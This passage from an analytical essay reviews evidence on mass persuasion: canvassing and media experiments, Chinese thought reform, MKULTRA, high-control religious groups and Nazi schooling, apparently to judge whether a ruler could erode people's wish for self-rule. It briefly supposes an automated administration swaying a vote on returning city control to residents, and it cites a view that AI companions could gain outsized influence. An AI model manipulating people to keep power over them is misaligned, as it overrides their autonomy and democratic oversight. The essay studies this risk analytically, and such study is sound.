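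A ruler with no rivals might therefore get larger and longer-lasting effects than any campaign in these studies. The experiments give this some support, but competition does not fully explain why the effects are small and brief. Perry's advertisements ran ten months before the general election, when there was little other campaigning, and their effect still vanished within a week. Some of the fading is probably ordinary forgetting, which a ruler could counter only by repeating the message. Even the 11-point effect in Philadelphia means that canvassers changed the choice of only about one in nine people they spoke to.

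### Changing what people see for weeks

Most of these messages took seconds or minutes. In September 2020, the same two political scientists tried to change what people watched over several weeks, and published the results in Broockman and Kalla (2025), *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they recruited roughly 800 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, who said they watched it about 14 hours a week. They offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, a rival channel, instead, and quizzed them to check that they did. This group averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week for more than three weeks.

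The Yale Alumni Magazine reports that viewers who switched from Fox became 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also thought worse of Donald Trump and became more aware of bias at Fox, but they did not change which party they identified with. Kalla said that most of them went back to Fox afterwards and that many of the effects seem to have faded, though he called the later data inconclusive.

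Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the effect to partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the networks report information selectively, depending on whether it helps their side. Much of what the participants learned from CNN was news that Fox had played down, so the experiment also suggests that a channel can maintain its viewers' opinions by leaving things out. A ruler who controlled every channel would not need loyal viewers to do this, but Broockman said at an event covered by PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their viewers don't want to watch anything else.

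The experiment probably understates the effect of switching channels completely. The researchers did not tell participants to stop watching Fox, as Truth or Fiction notes, and did not track what they read online. But few people would watch the other side's news for weeks without being paid.

During the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with the newest posts first for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the content that about 23,000 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded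 sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). This had no measurable effect on any of their eight main measures of attitudes. In both experiments, users still saw posts from many people who disagreed with one another, and no one was trying to lead all of the users to the same opinion.

Two more recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to increase or decrease the amount of hostile political content people saw for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Feelings towards the opposing party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users to either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven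 weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some current issues, but those who moved the other way did not become less conservative.

The effect probably persisted because the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. A persuader who changes whom people choose to listen to may not need to rely on their memory of a message or keep repeating it, because the new sources repeat it. But as in the cable experiment, users did not change the party they identified with.

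### The conversations that lasted

The main exception to the pattern of fading effects comes from door-to-door conversations about prejudice. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla worked with canvassers in South Florida who were trying to reduce hostility towards transgender people. The trial had 56 canvassers, some of them transgender, and 501 voters. The persuasive conversations lasted about ten minutes each, and control households had a conversation about an unrelated subject.

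Canvassers used a method called deep canvassing. They asked voters what they thought and listened without criticising the answer, then invited them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Prejudice against transgender people fell by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people had fallen between 1998 and 2012, and the change was still measurable three months later. The conversations also raised support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had seen arguments against the law. Transgender and non-transgender canvassers both succeeded.

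Later trials suggest that the non-judgemental exchange of personal stories set these conversations apart. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reported three experiments with 6,869 voters. Arguments about immigration alone had no lasting effect. Otherwise identical conversations in which canvassers and voters also exchanged stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

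Ordinary canvassers can't have failed only because their conversations were short, since ten minutes was enough for deep canvassers. Deep canvassers also had less competition, because voters had not spent months hearing both parties argue about the subject and had no label on a ballot paper to guide them. They also asked people to do some of the persuading themselves, using memories that would remain after the canvasser left.

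The deep canvassing trials show that a stranger can change an attitude many people had thought deeply rooted, and that the change can last for months, but not that strangers can create any attitude they like. Deep canvassing seems to work by connecting a subject with something people already care about, in this case the unfairness of being judged. The same method would more naturally strengthen the wish for self-rule, since most people can remember resenting someone who made decisions for them. A persuader trying to weaken that wish would have to draw on other memories, perhaps of feeling overwhelmed by responsibility. The trials also do not show how many people changed a little and how many changed completely.

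### What a control group can hide

All of these experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who have already received thousands. An American who joins an advertising study in middle age has seen commercials since childhood, and so has everyone in the control group. If decades of advertising had made both groups want more possessions, comparing them would not reveal it. Shapiro and colleagues also have to remove lasting differences between places to isolate the effect of advertising, so they cannot measure any slow change in a region's tastes.

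Coppock and colleagues make a similar point about their own work, which measured the effect of one additional advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. The advertisements worked about as well in closely fought states, where people see many more of them, as elsewhere. This suggests that viewers don't quickly become immune, but it can't show whether the effects add up. If they do, a whole campaign could have a far larger effect than any single advertisement.

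The experiments also provide little evidence about sources that have no rivals or that people have trusted for years. Canvassers are strangers, and many of the Fox viewers already distrusted CNN. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that friends and partners probably influence people much more than brief contacts do, and that an AI companion might come to resemble a friend or partner. Researchers can't randomly assign people a spouse or a childhood, so field experiments are unlikely to settle how much influence such relationships have.

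Finally, these experiments mostly measure votes, purchases and opinions on current issues, which are very different from a desire for self-rule. The closest thing to a deep commitment in these studies is party identification, which neither the CNN experiment nor the X experiment changed. Deeper desires are probably even harder to change with a few weeks of exposure in adulthood. But people usually first acquire their party loyalty from family and surroundings, which these experiments did not alter.

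### Close contests

Coppock and colleagues say that candidates may be right to pay for advertising, because even a small effect could decide a close race. The effects are larger in less prominent races, where voters know less about the candidates. Vavreck, one of the researchers, says in The New Republic that no single advertisement changes a race, but some voters remain persuadable, especially in contests lower down the ballot.

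Suppose a million people vote on whether to take back control of their city from an automated administration, and 501,000 intend to vote yes. The administration contacts everyone and persuades one in 800, or 1,250 people, to switch from yes to no. The proposal fails by 499,750 to 500,250. If the administration matched the average effect Kalla and Broockman found for ballot measure campaigns, it could overturn a lead of 53 to 47. But after either result, nearly half the voters would still want control back and could organise another vote.

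## Thought reform, prisoners of war and MKULTRA

In the early 1950s the Chinese police held some Westerners for years, cut them off from outside news, and spent most of every day trying to change their beliefs. The prisoners could not walk away, as a voter can from a canvasser, and their captors had more control over them than any advertiser or campaign has had over its audience.

In 1950 Edward Hunter, an American journalist and outspoken anti-communist who had interviewed Chinese refugees, introduced the word "brainwashing" for this treatment, translating a Chinese phrase. The Chinese Communists called it thought reform, and in 1951 they began a national campaign that made teachers and writers study approved texts and confess their errors. Hunter's word caught on during the Korean War, when American prisoners signed peace petitions and captured airmen confessed to germ warfare. Many people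 supposed that communist scientists had learned to condition humans as the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had conditioned dogs. In 1958 the House Committee on Un-American Activities published *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)*, a record of its consultation with Hunter.

Government researchers were more sceptical. In the CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* (1956), analysts complained that people used "brainwashing" for everything from mass schooling to the re-education of a few individuals, and that the word suggested secret eastern knowledge of drugs and hypnosis. Two New York doctors, Hinkle and Wolff, reached a similar view in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956) after examining people who had just left communist prisons, some for several weeks with months of follow-up. They traced the methods to tsarist police practice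 and the Communist Party's own rituals of self-criticism, and found no evidence that psychologists or other scientists had helped to develop the methods.

### What the captors did

Hinkle and Wolff describe how thought reform worked in the prisons of large Chinese cities. Police arrested the prisoner suddenly and accused him of something vague, such as "crimes against the people". He then usually spent time alone in a bare cell, where guards controlled his food, sleep, posture and visits to the latrine. Interrogators questioned him night after night, raised the pressure until he could hardly bear it, and then turned friendly and offered tea and cigarettes. Some interrogators manacled prisoners' arms behind their backs for days or weeks. Eventually the prisoner signed a confession, which at this stage he at best half believed.

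Soviet police generally stopped there, because they wanted a confession on which to base a sentence. The Chinese wanted a change that would last after release, so they moved the prisoner into a cell with about eight others. The group studied Marxist texts and discussed them until everyone gave the same approved answer. Lectures alone could take 56 hours a week. Each prisoner had to criticise himself and the others in detail, and the group attacked anyone who offered platitudes or merely repeated the instructor's words. After an unsatisfactory interrogation, a prisoner's cellmates might surround him and shout accusations for hours, a practice prisoners called "the struggle". Fellow prisoners also did more of the beating than the guards.

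Many prisoners broke down, weeping and depressed. They could end the ordeal by accepting the ideals that communism professed, such as equality and self-sacrifice, which many of them already partly shared. A prisoner who did so suddenly had friends and might move to an easier cell and teach newcomers. But once the prisoner seemed to be making progress, the interrogator often demanded a more extreme confession, and the cycle began again. Some prisoners went through this for four years.

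Soldiers held by the Chinese in Korea mostly received a cruder version of thought reform, with compulsory lectures, discussion groups and written autobiographies. Much of it worked by small steps. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, described how captors would first get a man to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and then to share it in a discussion or on the radio. In a passage quoted by the blog Global Dashboard, he says that only a few men avoided collaborating altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese.

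The social scientist Albert Biderman, who studied returned airmen for the US Air Force, was struck by how ordinary their captors' methods were. Police and inquisitors had used such methods for centuries. Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, sorted the methods into eight kinds: isolation, control of everything the prisoner perceived, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power, humiliation, and the enforcement of trivial rules. He left out torture because inflicting pain was neither necessary nor especially effective, and attempts that included violence were particularly likely to fail. Making a man stand at attention for days worked better, because the pain seemed to come from his own body and he spent his strength fighting himself.

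Ideology seems to have made Chinese interrogators less efficient at getting false confessions. They wanted a prisoner to invent his own crimes, describe them in detail and show remorse, but they seldom told him what to say. Biderman thought some prisoners who appeared to be resisting simply hadn't worked out what their captors wanted. North Korean interrogators who had not yet learned the communist method got false confessions faster.

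### How many collaborated

The enemy captured 7,190 Americans in Korea, and 2,730 of them (38%) died in the camps, according to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW* (1955). The report also gives investigators' findings on the 4,428 who came home. The share who collaborated depends on what counts as collaboration. The table combines the committee's figures with two from the researcher Julius Segal, which cover only Army prisoners.

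| Conduct | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fell short of the strictest standard of active resistance | – | 95% |
| Cooperated unduly, by Segal's criteria | – | 15% |
| Prompted an official inquiry | 565 | 13% |
| Remained under suspicion after the inquiry | 192 | 4% |
| Refused to come home | 21 | 0.5% |

The men in the fourth row were mostly not converts either. The committee's examples include an officer who allegedly confiscated other men's tobacco and remarked that more deaths meant more food, and a sergeant whom witnesses accused of stealing a wallet from a dying man. They probably collaborated for personal advantage. The committee thought sincere converts to communism were a tiny share of the prisoners.

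Even the 21 who stayed behind are poor evidence of conversion. Hinkle and Wolff report that most of them had a reputation as informers and expected to face charges at home, and that the Chinese had promised them education and a better living. Some were disappointed and soon returned, and most had left China by the mid-1960s. Clarence Adams, an African American soldier who stayed for twelve years, said he went there for an education and a life without racial discrimination, both of which he had wanted before his capture.

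False confessions were much more common. Interrogators pressed 78 airmen to confess to germ warfare, and 38 did, although they knew the charge was untrue. Air Force researchers found that resistance did not correlate with rank, education, religion or length of service. It also did not depend on how much physical pressure the captors used. Some men held out through months of brutality, while others gave in almost at once, sometimes after little more than a threat. Captors could often get the behaviour they wanted, but they could not predict who would give in.

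### Compliance and conversion

A prisoner who signs a false confession to get some sleep has complied, but he has been converted only if he still holds the new view once his captors can no longer punish or reward him. Compliance and conversion are hard to tell apart inside a prison, because a convert and someone pretending to be one would say the same things. HumRRO, a research organisation working for the US Army, faced the same problem when it interviewed Chinese soldiers about the thought reform they had gone through in their own army. Its researchers distinguished men who sympathised with the regime from men who had only adjusted outwardly.

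Prisoners' behavior after release distinguishes compliance from conversion better than any interview. The Marine colonel Frank Schwable, whose germ warfare confession was a propaganda success for the Chinese, retracted it after he came home. Biderman ranked responses to an interrogator from complete refusal to wholehearted identification with the captor. No airman under persistent pressure ended up at either extreme.

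The prisoners who most alarmed the public were a small number of Western civilians who crossed into Hong Kong praising the people who had jailed them. Hinkle and Wolff studied several of them closely and found that, before their arrest, they had rebelled against their parents' way of life, had few ties at home, and spoke fluent Chinese. Most were already sympathetic to socialism, and they had chosen to stay in China after the revolution. In prison, their intellectual sympathy became a commitment, which they expressed openly for up to several months. Most then returned to roughly their earlier views.

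Most other released prisoners said little about communism, and many were bitterly opposed to it. They talked to friends, read old newspapers, and compared what they learned with what their jailers had told them. Hinkle and Wolff call this reality testing, and they estimate that it more or less restored a person's earlier beliefs within months.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton found much the same. Beginning in 1953, he interviewed returning American servicemen, whose thinking soon went back to normal. He then interviewed 25 Westerners who had been held in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had fled after indoctrination in their universities, meeting some of them regularly for more than a year. *Chinese Communist "Thought Reform"* (1957) describes the Westerners' experience, and a 1961 book covers the full study. When Lifton visited many of the Westerners again after a few years, most had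 moved away from what they had learned in prison. But he also wrote about a Jesuit priest who remained sympathetic to the Chinese communists long after his release.

Schein argued that most changes faded because prisoners lost the social support for their new beliefs when they went home. He preferred the term "coercive persuasion" because the captors used force mainly to keep people in a situation where others could go on persuading them. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) divides the process into three stages. Captors first unfreeze a prisoner's beliefs by removing the people and routines that support them. The prisoner then changes, largely by learning from cellmates who have already changed. Finally, the new beliefs refreeze, but only if the people around him support them.

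Schein thought that religious orders and military academies use the same process, with less cruelty and more willing recruits. He also believed that the search for a single technique behind "brainwashing" had obscured what prisoners went through. A review in the CIA's own journal observed that a prisoner could hardly avoid producing a confession, and some sign of conversion if his captors demanded one. People still disagreed about how far prisoners accepted the new views against their will, and some doubted that anyone could tell.

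### MKULTRA

In 1953 the CIA began MKULTRA, a secret research programme on controlling human behaviour, partly because it feared that the communists were ahead. The programme ran for about ten years, and related CIA and military research lasted about twenty. The chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran MKULTRA, which funded 149 subprojects at some 80 universities, hospitals, prisons and other institutions. Researchers gave people LSD, sometimes without their knowledge, and tried hypnosis and electric shocks. The research tested whether a rich state with few scruples could reliably control a person's mind, though most of it did not involve persuasion.

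As far as anyone can tell, MKULTRA's researchers could wreck a person's mind but could not remake it. John Marks, who investigated the programme for a 1979 book, concluded that they had found no dependable method by 1963, and that their experiments caused amnesia or catatonia before they produced a usable agent. Gottlieb, who had run the programme, concluded as he prepared to retire in 1972 that the materials and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful in operations.

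The CIA's inspector general reviewed the programme in 1963 and objected mainly to drug tests on people who had not consented, which the agency then suspended. The Senate held hearings in 1977, after CIA staff found financial records that had survived an order to destroy the files. Senators concentrated on the secrecy and the harm to unwitting subjects, and the hearings revealed no working method of control.

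The missing files are a good reason for caution, especially since a successful technique would have been the thing most worth hiding, although some sign of it would probably have appeared in the CIA's operations since then. The larger limitation is that MKULTRA researchers mostly looked for quick ways to make unwilling people obey. Their failure is strong evidence against a drug or trigger that produces obedience on demand, but little evidence about what years of friendly contact might do.

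### Why the danger could be larger

The evidence that conversions faded is weaker than it looks. The Chinese people Lifton interviewed had all fled to Hong Kong, while anyone whom thought reform had thoroughly converted presumably stayed on the mainland, so his interviews with them probably overstate its failures. Hinkle and Wolff also identified the traits of susceptible people only after those people had changed, and nobody counted the people with the same traits who went through the same prisons without changing.

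Returning prisoners also had reasons to hide any new sympathies. Investigators were screening them for disloyalty, and praising Mao was risky in the United States of the early 1950s. Hinkle and Wolff observe that former prisoners voiced their pro-communist beliefs only in private. A former prisoner's silence at home may therefore have been compliance, just as his recitation of Marx in a Chinese prison may have been.

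Some changes lasted. Hinkle and Wolff compare thought reform to the conversions at religious revivals, which usually wear off but occasionally last for life. They say lasting converts were a small proportion, mostly people who were the most susceptible to begin with. They also cite an estimate that about 10% of the German soldiers in Soviet captivity developed some sympathy for communism, and note that Germany had a large communist party before Hitler. The captors, like the petition persuaders in the AI experiments, had the most success with people who were already inclined to agree with them.

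Several recent writers think scholars have been too quick to dismiss coercive persuasion. In *Dark Persuasion* (2021), the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale argues that it is real, whatever one thinks of the word "brainwashing", and that neuroscience and social media could make it more powerful. The historian Daniel Pick, in *Brainwashed* (2022), and the historian of science Rebecca Lemov, in *The Instability of Truth* (2025), also warn against dismissing the problem along with the Cold War myths about it. Lemov emphasises that people under this kind of influence often fail to recognise it. These writers are right that captors got a remarkable degree of compliance from ordinary people without any special science. This is a good reason to expect a better-equipped persuader to get more compliance, but weaker evidence that he would get more lasting conversions.

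Their most serious point is that if a ruler controlled the whole society, there would be nowhere to be released to. Nearly everything that undid thought reform happened after release, when people could speak freely and read what they liked. Hinkle and Wolff found that years of one-sided information distorted some beliefs in even the most sceptical prisoners. Control of a whole society could similarly distort people's beliefs about whether they still governed themselves.

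China itself provides some evidence of what happens when people cannot leave. Students in the Party's training schools went through a similar process and stayed enthusiastic while they were in the class group, and often later in a Party group. But many had relapses of tears and doubt, and some defected when they got the chance. Hinkle and Wolff thought that campaigns of lectures, group criticism and fear had produced only superficial conformity among the wider population. They were writing in 1956, seven years after the revolution, so they could not know what would happen to children who grew up under Communist rule.

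Thought reform also depended on the prisoner's wish to get out, the desire a ruler would most want to remove. This wish gave interrogators their hold over prisoners, and each step towards conversion offered some relief from confinement. A prisoner who no longer cared about leaving would have had much less reason to confess.

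## Joining and leaving rates in high-control religious groups

Members of a religious group in a free country can leave, unlike Chinese prisoners, but some groups still try to direct nearly everything a member does. The best-studied is the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. In *The Unification Church* (2018), the sociologist Eileen Barker describes how Moon could decide where his followers lived, what work they did and whom they married. Young Western converts in the 1970s believed Moon was the Messiah and gave up careers to sell flowers on the street for long hours.

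Parents often concluded that the church had brainwashed their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap the converts and hold them until they renounced the faith. Deprogramming was based on the theory that the church's methods were close to irresistible and that nobody could recover unaided. Researchers can check both claims by counting how many people joined and how many stayed. The usual measure is the retention rate, the share of a group's members who are still members after a stated time.

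### From the workshop to the second year

Barker, of the London School of Economics, began studying the church after a member offered her access. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) writes that she insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979.

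The brainwashing supposedly took place at these workshops. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, Sexton (1984) describes how hosts never left guests alone, showered them with affection, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church. The table shows what happened to every 1,000 people who attended.

| Stage | People remaining | Share of previous stage |
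|---|---|---|
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 | – |
| Joined for more than a week | 80 to 100 | 8–10% |
| Full-time members two years later | about 40 | 40–50% |

The second row gives a range because accounts of the book differ: Sexton gives 10%, and others give 8%. Either figure fits Barker's own summary that 90% did not join and that most who did left of their own accord within two years. A passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* gives looser figures, with under 25% joining for more than a week and 5% remaining after one year.

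According to the same passage, fewer than one in 200 people who visited a church centre at least once were still in the movement two years later. If everyone who stayed had gone through a workshop, the 40 lasting members from every 1,000 workshop guests would have come from at least 8,000 visitors. The church therefore lost most visitors before its intensive methods could begin.

The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980). He tested people at different points in a 21-day sequence of workshops. Barker puts the number of participants at 104, which means about 74 dropped out after the first two days, about 30 continued, and about nine joined.

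Galanter's tests suggest why. People who stayed past the second day liked the group more and accepted its creed more than those who left. But among the 30 or so who stayed, the eventual joiners accepted the church's teaching about as much as the roughly 20 who later dropped out, and felt no closer to the group. The joiners differed in having weaker personal ties outside it. With only nine joiners the comparison is fragile, but it agrees with Schein's view that released prisoners' new beliefs faded when nobody around them shared those beliefs.

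### Who joined, and what they knew

The converts Barker studied were mostly men in their twenties from middle-class homes, often happy ones. She found no strong sign that they were unusually suggestible, and British members resembled her British control group more than they resembled members in America or continental Europe. But when she asked what ideal they had been pursuing when they met the church, converts were more likely than other people to say they wanted "something" but did not know what. The church seems to have given a definite object to a wish that these people already had.

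Some recruiters also lied. Sexton reports that 18% of the American members Barker asked had not realised until after they joined that the group was Moon's church. They were still members when Barker asked them, so discovering the truth had not been enough to make them leave. Members told Galanter that about half of new members in the peak recruiting years of the early 1970s had come in through deception.

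In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes a weekend she spent under an assumed identity at Camp K, the Unification Church's training camp in Northern California. She saw none of the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but she was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her.

### How people left

The sociologist James Beckford estimated that about 75% of British recruits left the Unification Church within a year. This is faster than Barker's figures imply, perhaps because Beckford counted people who joined only very briefly. The Canadian psychiatrist Saul Levine, who studied young people in many kinds of radical group, concluded in the 1980s that about nine in ten went home within two years. These counts depend on who qualifies as having joined, but in all of them the usual stay was months or a few years.

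The sociologist Stuart Wright compared people who had voluntarily left three such groups with people who had stayed. Most of those who left felt wiser for the experience, and few thought they had been brainwashed. The review *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) lists several studies that all found that people who left on their own condemned their former group much less than people whom deprogrammers had extracted. This matters because supporters of the brainwashing account relied mostly on evidence from former members, especially deprogrammed ones.

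The share of all leavers who needed outside help is harder to establish. In a survey of 426 former members by Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague, 70% had been deprogrammed. Michael Langone, a psychologist critical of such groups, later surveyed 301 people from a wider range of groups and found that 13% had been deprogrammed, while 60% had left with no intervention. Neither sample was random. Langone's respondents had spent an average of 6.7 years in their groups, compared with 2.7 in the earlier survey, so people evidently could leave without help after a long stay.

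Deprogramming worked less well than its practitioners claimed. In a questionnaire published in a periodical for families worried about cults, 94 parents reported that the convert went back, at least for a time, after 37% of forced deprogrammings. Many of the other 63% would have left anyway, so they can't all count as successes. Barker adds that kidnapped members often returned more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

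### The brainwashing dispute

Margaret Singer, the clinical psychologist who did most to apply the idea of brainwashing to sects, had studied returned prisoners from the Korean War at an American army hospital. Psychologists and psychiatrists who shared her view drew on Lifton's account of thought reform. In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked her to lead a task force on the subject. Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) concluded in *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* that cults and some commercial training courses made widespread use of such techniques and had seriously harmed thousands of people.

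The association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the report in May 1987, saying that it lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" required for the association's approval. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, though opponents of the brainwashing account have often treated the rejection as a verdict on the theory. Court rulings did the theory more damage. In 1990 an American judge refused to let Singer testify about brainwashing in a fraud trial because scientists did not generally accept the theory, and American courts have since tended to exclude such testimony.

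Most sociologists sided with Barker, but their evidence had its own bias. They often studied groups with the groups' permission, and some attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for. Barker acknowledged in 1995 that social scientists had sometimes withheld damaging information about a movement because they feared people would use it to justify kidnapping members.

Singer's allies also read Barker's numbers differently. They found it remarkable that almost 4% of people who attended a short workshop were full-time members two years later. They pointed out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, and that those people went back to their jobs and families. The audiences were not alike, since anyone who agrees to spend a weekend with a religious group is already curious. Still, 4% is a high rate for a change as large as giving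 up a career, and few canvassers or advertisers have matched it.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought that both sides were wrong to focus on recruitment, which in his view only gives a group the opportunity to indoctrinate people. He argued that indoctrination then makes leaving harder, until members find the thought of it unbearable. A member who leaves might lose every friend, a spouse, a home and a livelihood, and may also expect damnation. On this account, a high dropout rate among newcomers is weak evidence about what the group can do to those who remain. Zablocki also complained that the two leading journals in the sociology of religion had published no article favourable to the brainwashing view, while more than a hundred had appeared elsewhere.

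Zablocki's argument that leaving becomes harder over time is hard to test with Barker's figures, which mostly cover the first two years. Suppose 100 people join and 40 remain after two years. If the same proportion leaves every two years, 16 will remain after four years and one after ten. If Zablocki is right, the losses should slow, and perhaps 20 or 30 might stay for life. The church kept some members for decades, which fits his view, but losses would also slow if the people who disliked the life left early and those who loved it stayed.

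Estimates over longer periods are harder to interpret because the starting number is uncertain. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of material on an online forum, includes a calculation that Scientology kept about 2% of its members over 50 years, or 165,000 people out of 8 million. The 8 million probably includes people who took a single introductory course. If so, the figure should be compared with the one in 200 centre visitors rather than the 40% of converts.

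### People born into the group

Children born to members are a better test than converts of whether a group can create a desire from the beginning, because converts have already had 20 years of other influences.

Members of the Unification Church believed that Moon's marriage ritual would let couples have children free of original sin. The children soon proved imperfect, and members revised their reading of the doctrine. Barker found in later research that a large majority of the first cohort of these children had left the movement. She gives no exact rate, but losing a large majority is no better than the church's record with outside recruits. In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, Barker also observes that such groups tend to loosen their boundaries once a second generation arrives, so the children may have had more influence on the group than it had on them.

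Jehovah's Witnesses take children to frequent meetings and on preaching visits, but in the Pew Research Center's 2014 survey of religion in America, only about 34% of adults raised as Witnesses still called themselves Witnesses. The figure was 64% for Mormons and 80% for Hindus, who have no central body to discipline them. Scholars estimate that about 85% of children raised among the Amish, a North American Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, join the church as adults. Pew asked people how they identified, while the Amish figure counts baptisms, but the gap between 34% and 85% is too large for that difference to explain.

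Childhood teaching cannot account for the gap either, because all of these groups teach their children intensively. Closed social ties look more important. Most Amish children attend Amish schools until about age 14, speak a German dialect at home and grow up to work among relatives. Witness children usually go to ordinary schools, where they encounter other ways of living every day. American Hindus are not closed off in this way, but their religion is tied to family and ethnic origin, which are hard to leave. The weak outside ties of Galanter's joiners also fit this explanation.

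The effect of the penalty for leaving is harder to separate from the effect of those ties. Both Jehovah's Witnesses and the Amish shun baptised members who break with the group, yet the Witnesses lose most of their children while the Amish keep most of theirs. An Amish teenager who leaves before baptism generally escapes formal shunning, so fear of it can't be the main reason so many accept baptism. But someone with eight years of schooling and few friends outside the group would find it hard to leave even if no one shunned him.

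When dissenters leave a group, it also looks more successful at shaping people than it is. Suppose 1,000 children grow up in a community, and the 200 who dislike its rules from the start all leave. A visitor would find 800 contented adults and might credit the upbringing, although it had changed nobody's wishes. A ruler of the whole world would still have the 200 as subjects, because they would have nowhere else to go. Barker's questionnaires asked 425 Unificationists when they had first accepted that Moon was the Messiah. Three were not yet certain, 4% gave no answer, and nobody denied it. She admits that the question was loaded, but the near-unanimity also reflects the fact that doubters kept leaving the movement.

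The Amish grow because they have large families. If they had only enough children to replace themselves, even an 85% retention rate would cut them to a fifth of their number in ten generations.

### Staying without wanting to stay

A retention rate measures how many people stay, which depends on what they would lose by leaving as well as on what they want. Suppose a woman rates life in her group at 3 and life outside at 5, but leaving would mean a loss of 4 in friends, housing and peace of mind. Leaving is worth 1 to her, so she stays. If a cousin then offers her a room and a job, and the loss drops to 1, leaving is worth 4 and she goes, though her preference for life outside hasn't changed. To learn whether a group has changed people's desires, a researcher would have to see what members do when they can leave with little loss, and few studies have managed that.

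The deaths at Jonestown in 1978 are the most extreme case of obedience in a modern sect, but they do not settle whether a group can overcome its members' desire to live. More than 900 followers of Jim Jones, an American preacher, died at their settlement in Guyana after a poisoning that they had rehearsed several times. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and Barker notes that several people had been shot while trying to escape into the jungle. Nobody can now tell how many of the adults wanted to die, how many gave up because they saw no way out, and how many feared being shot.

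Leaving is an equally imperfect sign that someone has changed their mind. Beckford found that former Unificationists tended to leave because of practical problems, such as uncomfortable living conditions, rather than because they had stopped believing. The late dropouts in Galanter's study believed as much as the converts. Someone can still want what a group offers but find the life too hard.

The example of the Amish suggests that members of high-control groups can give up a great deal of personal freedom without losing the wish for self-rule. The Amish accept strict rules about dress, work and technology, and an adult who breaks them may lose the company of his own family. But they have defended their right to live by those rules, and have objected when the state tried to make decisions they had left to their church. When Wisconsin fined Amish fathers for keeping their children out of high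 school, the case went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in the fathers' favour in 1972.

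## Natural experiments in societies that tried to remake their people

An American court let the Amish keep their children out of high school. Several twentieth-century governments gave parents no such choice. They ran the schools, the youth organisations and the radio, and had charge of children from age five or six. Most of their subjects could not leave. Some of these governments said openly that they meant to produce a new kind of person.

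### Comparing people who lived under different rulers

Sometimes a border or a date divides people who would otherwise have been much alike, and economists compare the two groups in what they call a natural experiment. Two regions may always have differed, and opinion may have been shifting even without the event being studied, so economists often compare the change in one region with the change in the other over the same period.

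Suppose a government introduces a new textbook in the north of a country and keeps the old one in the south. In the north, trust in the government rises from 50% in the last class to use the old book to 60% in the next class. In the south, it rises from 55% to 58% between the same two classes. Northern trust rose by 10 points, but 3 of those would probably have come without the new book, which leaves an effect of 7 points. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that trust would have risen equally in both regions without the new book. Nobody can observe whether that is true, though it is easier to believe if many regions changed books in different years.

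Unlike the field experiments on campaigns, a natural experiment can compare the effects of whole childhoods decades later. But the result includes the effects of everything that differed between the groups. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out that people who went to school under the Nazis also had different parents, media and daily lives from other generations, so differences in their attitudes may not come from their lessons.

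### Children of the Nazi years

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used a national survey that asked Germans seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They kept only people whose parents and grandparents were German, which left about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. The study counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, including whether Jews were partly to blame for their own persecution.

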